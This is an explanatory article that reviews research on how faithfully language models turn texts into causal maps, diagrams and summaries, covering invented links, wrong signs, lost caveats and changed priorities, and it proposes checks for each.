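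An algorithm first made the correct answer, a causal map joining made-up nouns from a list of 56, and then wrote a sentence for each link from a fixed template. With two nouns of the same sort, a sentence might be "The more plomets there are, the fewer grastors there are." Because the nouns are made up, a model can get the links only from the text, whereas it might get a link between foxes and rabbits from its training data. Unlike real texts, each of these texts also has exactly one correct map.

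Four of the texts contain a single link, 14 contain one feedback loop, and six contain several overlapping loops. To pass a test, a model had to find every link in the text, add no others, and give each link the right sign. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5 passed all 24 tests.

GPT-4o also found all the links and invented none, but it failed 14 tests because it got signs wrong. A plus sign means that two things change in the same direction, but GPT-4o didn't give a plus to links like "the less X, the fewer Y". Schoenberg and colleagues note that the same rule often confuses students.

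Together, the 11 models failed 123 of 264 tests. Of these failures, 60 involved only wrong signs, 17 only invented links and two only missing links. The other 44 involved several faults, which may have included invented links. So the models invented links in at least 6 percent of the tests and at most 23 percent, even though the texts required no interpretation.

In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) gave newer models 53 tests in the sd-ai framework. Three of Google's Gemini models passed all 24 tests of turning text into links, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 21. Among models running on a desktop computer, Kimi K2.5 passed 23 and Llama 4 Maverick only 12. Leitch describes the texts as covering subjects such as ecology and public health, whereas the texts in the original tests used nonsense nouns, so these scores may not be comparable with the original ones.

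In eight other tests, the models had to add links to an existing map without changing the rest. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all eight, but Kimi K2.5 passed only one. The desktop models tended to drop old links and invent new ones that closed feedback loops the text had only hinted at. Anyone who asks a model for a small change to a diagram should therefore recheck the existing arrows.

Instructions can encourage a model to add feedback loops. The sd-ai prompt stresses feedback because models had been drawing long chains without any. This emphasis suits a modeller who expects feedback in the system, but if an author described only a chain, the model has invented the arrow that turns it into a loop.

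Leitch also reports that, in tests that limited the size of the map, models used over the internet added extra links 33 percent of the time and desktop models 49 percent. In the original suite, the task in such tests is to produce a map that explains the American Revolution or road rage, and many different maps would be acceptable. A model that adds extra links has therefore ignored the size limit, but has not necessarily misrepresented a text.

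### Research papers and their authors' own diagrams

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) used much harder texts. Its benchmark, ReCITE, contains 292 research papers, each with a causal loop diagram drawn by the paper's own authors. Economics students copied the diagrams into lists of links. A second person also copied 37 of them, and the two versions agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 for links. That figure shows only that people can reliably copy arrows from a picture, which is much easier than finding causal links in a text.

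The average text is about 40,000 characters, and the average diagram has 25 nodes and 37 links. The model receives the text without its figures, along with the number of nodes to draw. Before the test, another model removed passages that explicitly described the diagram, such as tables of its links, because they would have revealed the answer.

A model judge, DeepSeek v3.2, then compares the generated map with both the authors' diagram and the text. It scores each link's precision against both, and the higher score counts. This is fairer than the usual comparison with a single reference, since a paper may discuss a cause that its authors didn't draw.

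For recall, only the authors' diagram counts, and important links count for more:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $c_i$ measures how well the generated map captures the authors' link $i$, and $w_i$ is the importance that the judge assigns to that link. The judge bases importance on a link's role in the diagram, so the weights may not reflect what the authors emphasised in the text.

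The table shows five of the ten models. The last two columns give shares of all the links that a model drew.

| Model | Link precision | Link recall | F1, nodes and links | Match the authors' diagram | No support in diagram or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.535 | 33% | 12% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.510 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.501 | 31% | 10% |
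| DeepSeek R1 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.460 | 27% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.295 | 17% | 34% |

The last column is the closest measure of how often a model invents links. In a map with 30 links by Claude Opus 4.5, three or four would have no basis in the paper, roughly 16 would have some basis in the text but not appear in the authors' diagram, and about ten would match the diagram. Saklad and colleagues say that 85 to 90 percent of links had some support in the text. That range fits the strongest models, but the figure for Llama 3.1 8B is 66.5 percent. The support figures also include links that the judge found in the authors' diagram but not in the text.

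The real rate of invented links may well be higher, because the judge's standard for support is loose. It accepts a link if a reader could reasonably infer it, and one of its labels covers relationships that are possible but only weakly supported. No label records whether a claim is hedged or who is making it. If a paper reports that some critics blame subsidies for soil erosion and then rejects the idea, the judge could accept an arrow from subsidies to erosion because the text mentions the claim.

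Models seldom reversed the authors' arrows. The paper reports reversals in under 1.1 percent of matched links, but the figures for each model are consistent only if that is a share of all the links the model drew. As a share of matched links, reversals range from about 2 to 4.5 percent. ReCITE doesn't record plus and minus signs, so it can't detect the most common mistake in the sd-ai tests.

The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. Four candidate judges ranked maps in much the same order (correlations between 0.78 and 0.91), but two of them differed by about 0.12 on average when scoring the same maps. A score of 0.535 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same judge. Saklad and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may not fully agree with human experts.

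The strongest models in the benchmark date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Scores within the benchmark improved only modestly, though, from 0.460 for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, to 0.535 for Claude Opus 4.5, released ten months later. The project's code page (Saklad, *ReCast*) still lists DeepSeek R1 as the best model, with 0.477, and apparently predates the newer tests.

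### Scores that don't need a judge

A program can compare two causal maps without reading the source text, which takes less work. In *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs*, Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025) selected nine similarity measures from more than 40 and tried them on 2,000 causal loop diagrams that a model had generated from one description. They found that each measure captures a different aspect of similarity, and they recommend using several.

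Some of the measures would miss the errors that matter most for faithfulness. One doesn't penalise extra elements, so a model could add arrows without lowering its score. Another ignores link labels and would give the same score if every plus became a minus.

As a different shortcut, Saklad and colleagues used a neural network to turn each map into a list of numbers, then measured how close the lists were. GPT 5.2 scored 0.927 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.909, even though the judge had given them 0.510 and 0.295. Because this measure barely separates the two models, no one can rely on it to decide whether a particular diagram is safe to use.

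### Rain, sunshine and grain in the Qinba Mountains

Saklad and colleagues look more closely at one paper, a study of how people make a living in the Qinba Mountains. Part of the authors' diagram shows precipitation, sunshine and arable land each increasing total grain output. According to the text, land and climate are "the fundamental conditions for agricultural production", and the researchers chose these three measures to represent a county's natural capital.

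DeepSeek R1 and a human economist mapped the same text:

| Authors' diagram | DeepSeek R1 | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation → grain output | missing | Precipitation → household income |
| Sunshine → grain output | missing | Sunshine → household income |
| Arable land → grain output | Arable land → cash crops | Arable land → household income |
| – | Flexible loans → cash crops | – |

DeepSeek R1 found one of the four nodes and none of the three links in the authors' diagram, and it drew two links that the diagram doesn't have. It justified the arable land link with "if less land, shift to cash crops". That is a sensible theory about farming, but the model supplied it, and a reader of the finished map would credit it to the authors.

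The omissions are less clear-cut. The paper lists precipitation among the constants of its simulation, a point that appears in DeepSeek R1's reasoning. A constant never changes, so leaving it out of a diagram of what changes what might be reasonable. The passage about natural capital also explains how the researchers measured something, which isn't quite the same as saying that rain increases the grain harvest.

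The economist's map is meant to show that people can do the task, but it is only one person's map of part of one paper. Although it includes all three causes, its arrows go straight to household income, skipping the grain output and the county's GDP. Under exact matching, the economist would also have found none of the three links. Saklad and colleagues count this version as a valid summary of the longer path, and they are probably right.

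### Why a low recall doesn't prove much

A recall of 0.305 suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 missed most of what the authors thought. Some of those links, however, were hard or impossible to find in the text it received. About 12 percent of the nodes in the authors' diagrams never appear there. If they are spread evenly, the chance that both ends of a link appear in the text is

$$0.877^2 \approx 0.77,$$

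so nearly a quarter of the links have at least one end that the text doesn't mention. A model that drew those links would have to guess. Removing the passages that described the diagrams probably made this worse, since authors are most likely to explain an arrow in exactly those passages.

The papers also contain far more causal links than their diagrams show. A paper on school meals might mention that hunger harms concentration, that poverty causes hunger, and that tired cooks waste food. If its diagram is about budgets, it may include only the last link. Another mapper could draw the first two without misrepresenting the paper.

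An experiment in the same paper suggests that choosing the nodes is a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave the models the names of all the nodes, Claude Opus 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.551 for links. Without the names, its F1 was 0.297 when the judge looked only at links and only at the authors' diagram. By this comparison, knowing the nodes nearly doubled the score, although the two figures come from different ways of matching. Saklad and colleagues see little improvement and conclude that causal reasoning is the main problem, but they compare 0.551 with 0.535, a score that covers nodes and links together.

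Nobody had a second team of researchers draw diagrams from the same 292 texts, so we don't know what recall a person would reach. The closest figure comes from an easier task in *iTAG* (2026), a study of texts with known causal links. Given a fixed list of three to ten concepts per text, 11 trained annotators marked only the direct causal links that each medical, business or legal text supports. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79, just short of the usual standard for reliable data. People evidently agree fairly well about causes when the concepts are already chosen.

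### Causes that the text never states

ReCITE also has a different purpose from a test of faithfulness. Saklad and colleagues give the example of a short text in which athletes spend extra time training, coaches notice better attitudes, and competition results beat expectations. In their view, the correct map shows practice improving both confidence and performance, and confidence improving performance. They point out that a reader can infer these links even if the text states none of them.

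Those arrows are probably right about sport, but the text reports only three events, and its author might have gone on to attribute all of them to a new coach. Someone checking the diagram against the author's claims would find all three arrows unsupported. People make a similar leap when they infer causation from a chart of two correlated quantities. ReCITE rewards models for inferring causes, so a good score doesn't show that a model can avoid doing so when a user wants only the author's claims.

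The order in which a text presents events can also produce such arrows. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave models short, often synthetic stories and found that they tended to treat events told earlier as the causes of events told later. If a report begins "The match was off. A storm had flooded the pitch", the effect comes first, and a model with this tendency could draw the arrow backwards. The risk is greater in texts that mention events in order without explaining them, as minutes and case notes do. The models in that study are old by now, but a checker can easily repeat the test by swapping the order of two sentences, adjusting the tenses to keep the meaning the same, and seeing whether the arrow changes.

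### What the interviewees claim

In another kind of causal map, each arrow means only that somebody claimed the link. Powell and Cabral (2025), in *AI-assisted causal mapping*, trace their method to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. His 1976 rules for coding documents let researchers map the causes and effects that a political leader had asserted, whether or not the leader was right.

Powell and Cabral had GPT-4 map interviews with people who had received aid from an agriculture and nutrition programme. According to a summary by Causal Map (2025), the company whose software they used, the model had to list every causal claim in 163 statements, with the cause, the effect and the exact words supporting the link. It had to ignore wishes and hypothetical cases, and it didn't judge how strong an effect was or whether the speaker was right.

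Human raters then checked each link on four criteria: whether it joined the right two things, whether the speaker had made a causal claim, whether the claim was about something real rather than hypothetical, and whether the arrow pointed the right way. Without a list of suggested labels, the model produced 180 links, and 84 percent met all four criteria. With a partial list taken from experts' earlier coding, it produced 172 links, and 87 percent met all four.

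So between 22 and 29 links in each map had some fault, but not all were invented. A later summary, Causal Map (2026), attributes most errors to small problems with labels or to "noise". GPT-4 was already outdated when the study appeared, so a current model would probably do better. But the company was testing its own product on a sample from only three sources, and it describes the data as relatively easy and the rating as informal.

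The evidence on omissions is weaker. The model and the human coders found similar numbers of links, but two lists of 180 links can contain mostly different links. The researchers also compared overview maps that kept only the most frequent nodes and links, and judged them broadly similar. However, the model preferred labels like "received training" where the human coders wrote "increased knowledge". Causal Map considers both reasonable. An evaluator might not, because people can attend a training course without learning anything, and the evaluation is presumably meant to find out whether they learned.

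### A claimed cause and an asserted one

The quotations make errors easier to find. In the road charge example, a model drew an arrow labelled "causes" from "charge" to "less traffic". If that arrow came with its quotation, a checker could see that the passage has "after" and not "because". If the speaker were named too, the checker could also see that the point came from supporters of the charge and not from the author.

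A quotation can still mislead if it is too short. The author goes on to say that fuel prices rose that year, which someone who checked only the quoted words would miss. Quotations also don't help reveal omissions, because a missing link has no quotation to check.

Combining claims from several people can also suggest a causal path that none of them described. Suppose one farmer says that the training raised her yields, and another, who never had any training, says that higher yields paid for his children's school fees. The combined map shows training leading to higher yields, which lead to school fees. Each arrow is faithful and supported by a good quotation, but many readers will follow the path and conclude that the training helped to pay for school, which neither farmer said. If the map records who made each claim, a checker can at least test whether any one person described the whole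 path. Causal Map advises checking a link before making a high-stakes decision that depends on it.

If the arrows mean only that one thing causes another, readers can't make that check. They also can't tell whether an arrow is based on 40 interviews or one, or on a measurement or a guess. A causal map of a single report has the same weakness when the report quotes other people's views. The simplest remedy is to label the arrows "the authors claim", "critics claim" and so on. The labels take up space, but they keep the map faithful to its source even where the claims are false.

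### A cycle that the article never mentions

A causal map can also produce statements that no single arrow contains. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, used language models to draw fuzzy cognitive maps, which are causal maps that a computer can run as simulations. Each link has a weight between −1 and 1, and each node has a level between 0 (inactive) and 1 (active). At each step, the program works out a node's next level from the nodes that point to it:

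$$C_j(t+1) = \Phi\left(\sum_i C_i(t)\, w_{ij}\right).$$

Here $C_i(t)$ is the level of node $i$ at step $t$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from $i$ to $j$, and $\Phi$ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Many maps eventually settle into a fixed state or repeat the same few states forever. The repeating sequence is called a limit cycle, which is different from a loop of arrows in the map.

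Panda and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors about the promise of AI. The model listed the nouns, kept those that could increase or decrease, and then looked for text linking each pair, which it quoted as evidence. The resulting map had 15 nodes and settled into a four-step cycle. In the first step, people use generative AI widely and human knowledge grows. In the second, leaders govern more ethically, but risks increase. In the third, misinformation spreads while education improves. In the fourth, people use AI widely again, but without ethical leadership.

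Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the article never mentions this cycle, but they argue that the article implies it. A smaller example shows why that argument is doubtful. Suppose an author writes that AI errors spread misinformation and that misinformation causes more AI errors. The map has two nodes and two positive links. In the simplest version of the simulation, a node is on if the sum of its incoming influences is above zero, and off otherwise. If errors start on and misinformation starts off, the two alternate forever. If both start on, both stay on. The author wrote that the two problems make each other worse and said nothing about them alternating. The alternation comes from the starting state and from the rule that every node updates at once.

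To check their method, the researchers had a person map one paragraph of the article and compared the result with the model's map. The person drew four nodes and five links, and the model drew five nodes and six links, but both maps settled into the same two-step cycle on the nodes they shared. Since very simple maps can produce such a cycle, the match is weak evidence that the links are right.

One link appears to have the wrong sign, which suggests that the links need checking. The paper describes the link from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth" as negative, which would mean that fewer citations make the truth easier to discern. The sentence quoted in support says the opposite, that the lack of citations makes it difficult to tell truth from misinformation. The mistake may be in the paper's wording and not in the map. Either way, a reader can spot it in seconds by comparing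 the quotation with the sign, but it would be very hard to detect from the simulation's output.

The cycle also depends on which model draws the map. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced a map with 20 nodes from the same article and instructions. When Panda and colleagues combined the two maps with equal weight, the result no longer followed the four-step story. It alternated between "human knowledge" and "human understanding", although the article says that complex AI advances knowledge but not understanding.

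## Lost caveats and changed priorities in summaries of studies, legal texts and debates

A caveat is often only a word or two, and a phrase like "above all" can mark an author's main reason. A model can easily drop either when it shortens a text, even if every box and arrow in the resulting diagram matches the reference. Researchers have measured these losses much more thoroughly in prose summaries than in diagrams. Diagrams probably do no better, since a box holds fewer words than a paragraph.

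### Findings that become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Most of the summaries were of abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

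- Generics, which describe a whole category without a word like "many" or "most", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- Conclusions in the present tense. One study found that caffeinated coffee "did not" lead to significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a summary changed this to "does not".
- Recommendations, such as that doctors should consider a certain diet, where the study only reported a result.

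Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

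Overall, asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something think of it more. They didn't test this explanation.

They also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But those experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might do worse.

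The measure depends heavily on verb tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown of changes by the four older models, the number of summaries that became broader equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present in every condition, which makes sense because generics are in the present tense by definition. Some of these changes are slight. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery but kept the limit to adults with obesity. Other changes matter much more. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "effective and safe" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

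Nearly all diagrams would fail the measure if it were applied unchanged, since labels like "reduces" are in the present tense and many boxes have no verb. A version for diagrams should ignore tense and check whether the population, dose, duration and comparison are still there. The wording of a short label can still mislead. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and models differ in how they interpret generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which a diagram could easily show as two boxes and an arrow.

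### Newer models and stronger claims

Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers or rewrite them as news. The model GPT-5.4 mini then rated whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. The table shows the news results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

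| Model | More certain than the source | Less certain | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 46% |

Most of the models in the study strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite, so reviewers should also look for caveats the model added. By the same measure, real news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 24 percent of cases. In a separate test on whole abstracts, five smaller models changed 15 to 25 percent of the claims and, depending on the model, strengthened claims about 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them.

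These figures are rough because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Agreement among the human raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was only about 0.25. The model judge matched the average human opinion somewhat better than a typical individual rater did.

Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20 percent of sentences from radiology reports after one round and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Systems that summarise a text, extract its claims and shorten them into labels also rewrite the same claim several times, so they may carry a similar risk.

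Neither study found a reliable remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model's output less random, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at that setting. In the newer study, telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced changes in news rewriting from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

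Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, ran a test closer to what a diagram checker needs. They paired each expression of certainty in 1,200 clinical documents with the condition it applied to, such as "possible" with "pneumonia". They then had three models summarise the documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients, and checked whether each of the 9,184 pairs was preserved. Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries kept 55 percent of the conditions, and 43 percent of those kept their original level of certainty. This means that only about 24 percent of the pairs kept both. When the model was instructed to preserve uncertainty, about 42 percent did, the best result in the study.

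When a condition survived without its original level of certainty, the models had usually stated it as plain fact. More than a third of the pairs are negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these results don't concern only hedges. The program that found the pairs also made mistakes, and human reviewers judged 82 percent of a sample correct. Separating missing conditions from changed ones is still useful, because a model can avoid losing caveats by leaving out every claim that has one.

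### A caveat check for diagrams

A similar check for diagrams would list every hedge, condition, scope limit and exception in the source text, and tie each one to the claim it limits. The checker would then record whether the caveat survives in a node, on a link or nowhere. Here is an invented passage:

> Night deliveries may disturb the sleep of people on the main road if the lorries run on diesel. Poor sleep may cause accidents at work, except among people who can start late.

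Suppose a model draws three boxes, "Night deliveries", "Poor sleep on the main road" and "Accidents at work". It labels the first arrow "causes" and the second "may cause".

| Caveat | Kind | Claim it limits | Where it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" | hedge | deliveries disturb sleep | nowhere |
| "people on the main road" | scope | deliveries disturb sleep | in a node |
| "if the lorries run on diesel" | condition | deliveries disturb sleep | nowhere |
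| "may" | hedge | poor sleep causes accidents | on a link |
| "except among people who can start late" | exception | poor sleep causes accidents | nowhere |

Two of the five caveats survive. If the second arrow also said "causes", readers would probably conclude that night deliveries cause accidents at work. The author wrote only that each step might happen. Suppose the author thinks each has a 60 percent chance of being true. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is

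$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36.$$

If the two steps aren't independent, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. The chain is at most as certain as its weaker step, and usually less so, but without the hedges it looks like an established fact.

A chain can also mislead when it omits the limits on each finding's scope. If the sleep finding came from a survey of pensioners and the accident finding from a factory, both may apply to hardly anyone. Readers can notice this only if the diagram shows who was studied.

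The checker should make the list from the full text before seeing the diagram. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model usually read a paper's main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Interviews and videos need extra care because speakers hedge informally, with phrases like "I guess". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese medical videos contained fewer conversational hedges than the transcripts but more formal ones. Counting only formal hedges would have made the summaries look more cautious than the transcripts.

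Scope limits are easy to miss because they often look like background. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives instructions for writing test texts full of them. One example is a rise in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in one region during one quarter, which a careless summary could report as a worldwide trend. Running a diagram tool on a few texts like this would quickly show whether it keeps such limits.

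A few rules would make results easier to compare. A general note such as "findings may vary" shouldn't count as preserving a caveat, because it isn't tied to any claim. If the diagram omits the whole claim, the checker should record a missing claim rather than a lost caveat. Not every lost caveat is serious, so before checking the diagram, the checker should mark which of the source's caveats would change a reader's view of the argument.

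Models could do some of this work. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly to identify the level of certainty, it was correct 78 percent of the time, although it preserved that level less than half the time when summarising without special instructions. Having a model list the caveats before it draws anything may therefore help. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has questions for model judges that would need little adaptation, such as whether a summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out words like "may" or "suggests". Gemini had the most trouble distinguishing "possible" from neighbouring levels, so a checker will probably get more consistent results from recording each caveat as kept, changed or gone than from grading its exact strength.

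### A graph with places for caveats

A diagram is more likely to preserve a caveat if its format has a place for one. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name for analysing arguments across several documents. The program turns the documents into a graph based on Toulmin's scheme, in which qualifiers and rebuttals have their own nodes. In the paper's example, a city debates whether to build protected bike lanes. The evidence is that streets with such lanes have fewer injuries, and the warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. A qualifier limits the proposal to busy urban corridors, and a rebuttal excludes places where losing a traffic lane would block emergency vehicles.

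The program allows only certain links. A rebuttal can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant. Because the warrant has its own node, a mapper can draw an undercut as an ordinary arrow to that node. A qualifier can apply only to a claim, which is a problem when an author limits the evidence. In the road charge passage, the survey of commuters covered only the winter. If the survey is mapped as evidence, the mapper has to put that limit in the text of its node or draw it as a rebuttal, and a rebuttal could make the author's own caveat look like a critic's objection.

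In one of Vink and colleagues' worked scenarios, a researcher uses such a graph to examine whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of support and only four against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. In a trial with patients, tumours responded in 28 percent of those who got the combination and 36 percent of those who got the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug depends on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people. No paper states this assumption, so the program marks it as inferred. The researcher then replaces the claim with a narrower one about mice.

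The researcher in this scenario had to notice the problem and add the limit, so a place for qualifiers doesn't ensure that a model will fill it. Vink and colleagues evaluated the program with three scenarios and feedback from four experts. They took the extracted graph as given, so their study doesn't show how many of a document's caveats the model finds. The caveat check would measure this.

### Which arguments a summary keeps

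A summary that leaves out an author's main argument also changes the author's priorities. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) present Argument Representation Coverage, a method that measures how much of a text's important arguments a summary keeps. A model first splits each important argument into small facts. A model judge then decides whether the summary covers each fact, omits it or gets it wrong. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers correctly, and the summary's score is the average over all the arguments.

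Their example is a court case about a search warrant. The arguments include the issue before the court, the judge's reasoning and the conclusion. The summary mentions the warrant but not that police were looking for weapons after an attempted robbery, so it covers one of the three facts in the issue. It also covers one of three facts in the reasoning and everything in the conclusion:

$$\frac{0.33 + 0.33 + 1}{3} \approx 0.56.$$

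Elaraby and Litman tested eight fairly small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 1,049 Canadian legal cases and 40 computer graphics papers. Labelled arguments make up only about 8 percent of the text of the legal cases but two thirds of the human summaries. On these cases, the best model scored 0.73 and the human summaries 0.98. On the graphics papers, the best model scored about 0.80 and the human summaries between 0.81 and 0.84, depending on the judge.

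The gap on legal cases may be partly an artefact. The list of important legal arguments apparently comes from the human summaries, which would guarantee those summaries a nearly perfect score. A second lawyer's summary of the same case would probably score well below 0.98. For the graphics papers, the list came from separate ratings of each sentence's relevance, and the best model did almost as well as people.

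Nearly all the errors were omissions. In the full set of legal cases, the models left out 28 to 47 percent of the facts and got 3 to 6 percent wrong. They drew mostly on the beginning and end of a document, so it is worth checking arguments in the middle carefully. Coverage also tended to be lower when the important arguments came later in a legal case, but their position explained less than 5 percent of the variation in coverage.

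Coverage also varied by kind of argument. In a sample of 100 legal cases, six of the eight models covered conclusions best, and seven covered the issue before the court worst. A diagram with the same bias would show what the court decided but not make clear what the dispute was about. In the graphics papers, the models tended to neglect claims about earlier research. These comparisons use a score that counts the same shortfall more heavily for rarer kinds of argument, which affects the ranking. Elaraby and Litman also ran the analysis without this adjustment to rule it out as the cause of the differences.

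The method's results correlated moderately with legal experts' judgments (0.59 on 87 summaries), compared with 0.54 for a simple count of shared words. Its main advantage is that it shows which arguments the summary omitted and which it misstated.

Applying it to a diagram would require changing what counts as covered. A fact might appear in a box with no link to the conclusion it supports, so the judge should check the link as well as the words. The method also doesn't penalise clutter, so a diagram that included everything would get full marks. Because the method gives an argument the same credit wherever it appears, it would not detect that the road charge diagram demotes the main reason, even with importance weights like those in ReCITE.

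### For and against in parliamentary debates

A summary can also change priorities by presenting a contested proposal as widely supported. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to detect this. Every numbered provision in a proposal becomes a node, and a model links arguments from the speeches to the provisions, or to each other, as support or attack. The method builds one graph from the debate and another from its summary. Because both graphs contain the same provisions, it can compare them without matching individual arguments.

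Five measures describe the graphs:

- the share of arguments that connect to any provision
- the share of the arguments about a provision that favour it
- whether a provision's status under a formal rule for accepting arguments is the same in both graphs
- whether a provision has net support or net opposition in both graphs
- whether a provision's strength in the summary is within 0.1 of its strength in the debate

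A provision's strength starts at 0.5 and moves towards 1 with support or towards 0 with opposition:

$$\text{strength} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times (\text{support} - \text{opposition}).$$

In the case study, each argument starts with a strength of 0.2. Two independent arguments on the same side combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. A provision with two such arguments on each side therefore has a strength of 0.5. If a summary drops both opposing arguments, the strength rises to 0.68.

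Cunningham and colleagues applied this to two European Parliament debates held between 2006 and 2008, which Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku summarised. The table shows the share of provisions that passed the last two measures, along with BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning.

| Summary | Same side as in the debate | Strength within 0.1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1, Sonnet | 26% | 52% | 0.82 |
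| Debate 1, Haiku | 19% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Debate 2, Sonnet | 53% | 40% | 0.84 |
| Debate 2, Haiku | 47% | 0% | 0.84 |

BERTScore gives the summaries similar scores, but the new measures separate them. One provision in the second debate called for continuing a programme to improve regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The graph of Haiku's summary has three arguments for the provision and one against, while the graph of Sonnet's has five for and six against.

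The method probably exaggerates how one-sided Haiku's summary was. With three independent arguments for the provision and one against, the strength would be only 0.64. To reach 0.89, the supporting arguments must themselves have gained support. In the graph of a debate, an argument from a speech can support only earlier ones, so loops are impossible. The graph of a summary has no such rule. If two arguments support each other there, each makes the other stronger until both reach 1. With one opposing argument of strength 0.2, the provision's strength is then

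$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.90.$$

Cunningham and colleagues list the strengths of seven provisions in Haiku's summary, four of which are exactly 0.90. Loops are a likely explanation, although the summary does seem to have left out much of the opposition.

Some of the provisions also switched sides only narrowly. A change from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a switch from opposition to support, but it is hardly a serious distortion. The links are uncertain too. Claude Haiku 4.5, which built the graphs, classified 68 percent of a test set correctly, and human coders agreed with each other on 77 percent. In one case, the model counted a speaker's remark that isolation is not an option as an argument for the regulation programme, although the remark has little to do with it.

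The method would be easier to apply to a diagram than to a summary, because an argument map already shows its links. Only the source text would need mapping, and the same rule about loops should apply to both graphs. But the balance between the two sides can differ from the author's priorities. An author may list six minor objections and still think one reason outweighs them all, but the method would make the objections look stronger.

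### A priority check for diagrams

A priority check should compare the author's stated ranking of reasons with the size, level and order of the nodes. Before seeing the diagram, two people would each list the pairs of reasons that the author ranks and quote the words that show the ranking, such as "mainly", "above all" or "a minor benefit". They would keep only the pairs they agree on. They wouldn't treat a reason as ranked higher just because it comes first or gets more space, since authors often save their main reason for last.

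The checker would then look at how the diagram treats each pair. The more important reason should have the larger box, be fewer links away from the main claim, and come earlier in the order in which people are likely to read the diagram. For each of these features, the diagram can keep the author's ranking, reverse it or show a tie. The score for a feature is

$$\frac{\text{pairs kept} - \text{pairs reversed}}{\text{all ranked pairs}},$$

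which is 1 if the diagram keeps every ranking and −1 if it reverses them all.

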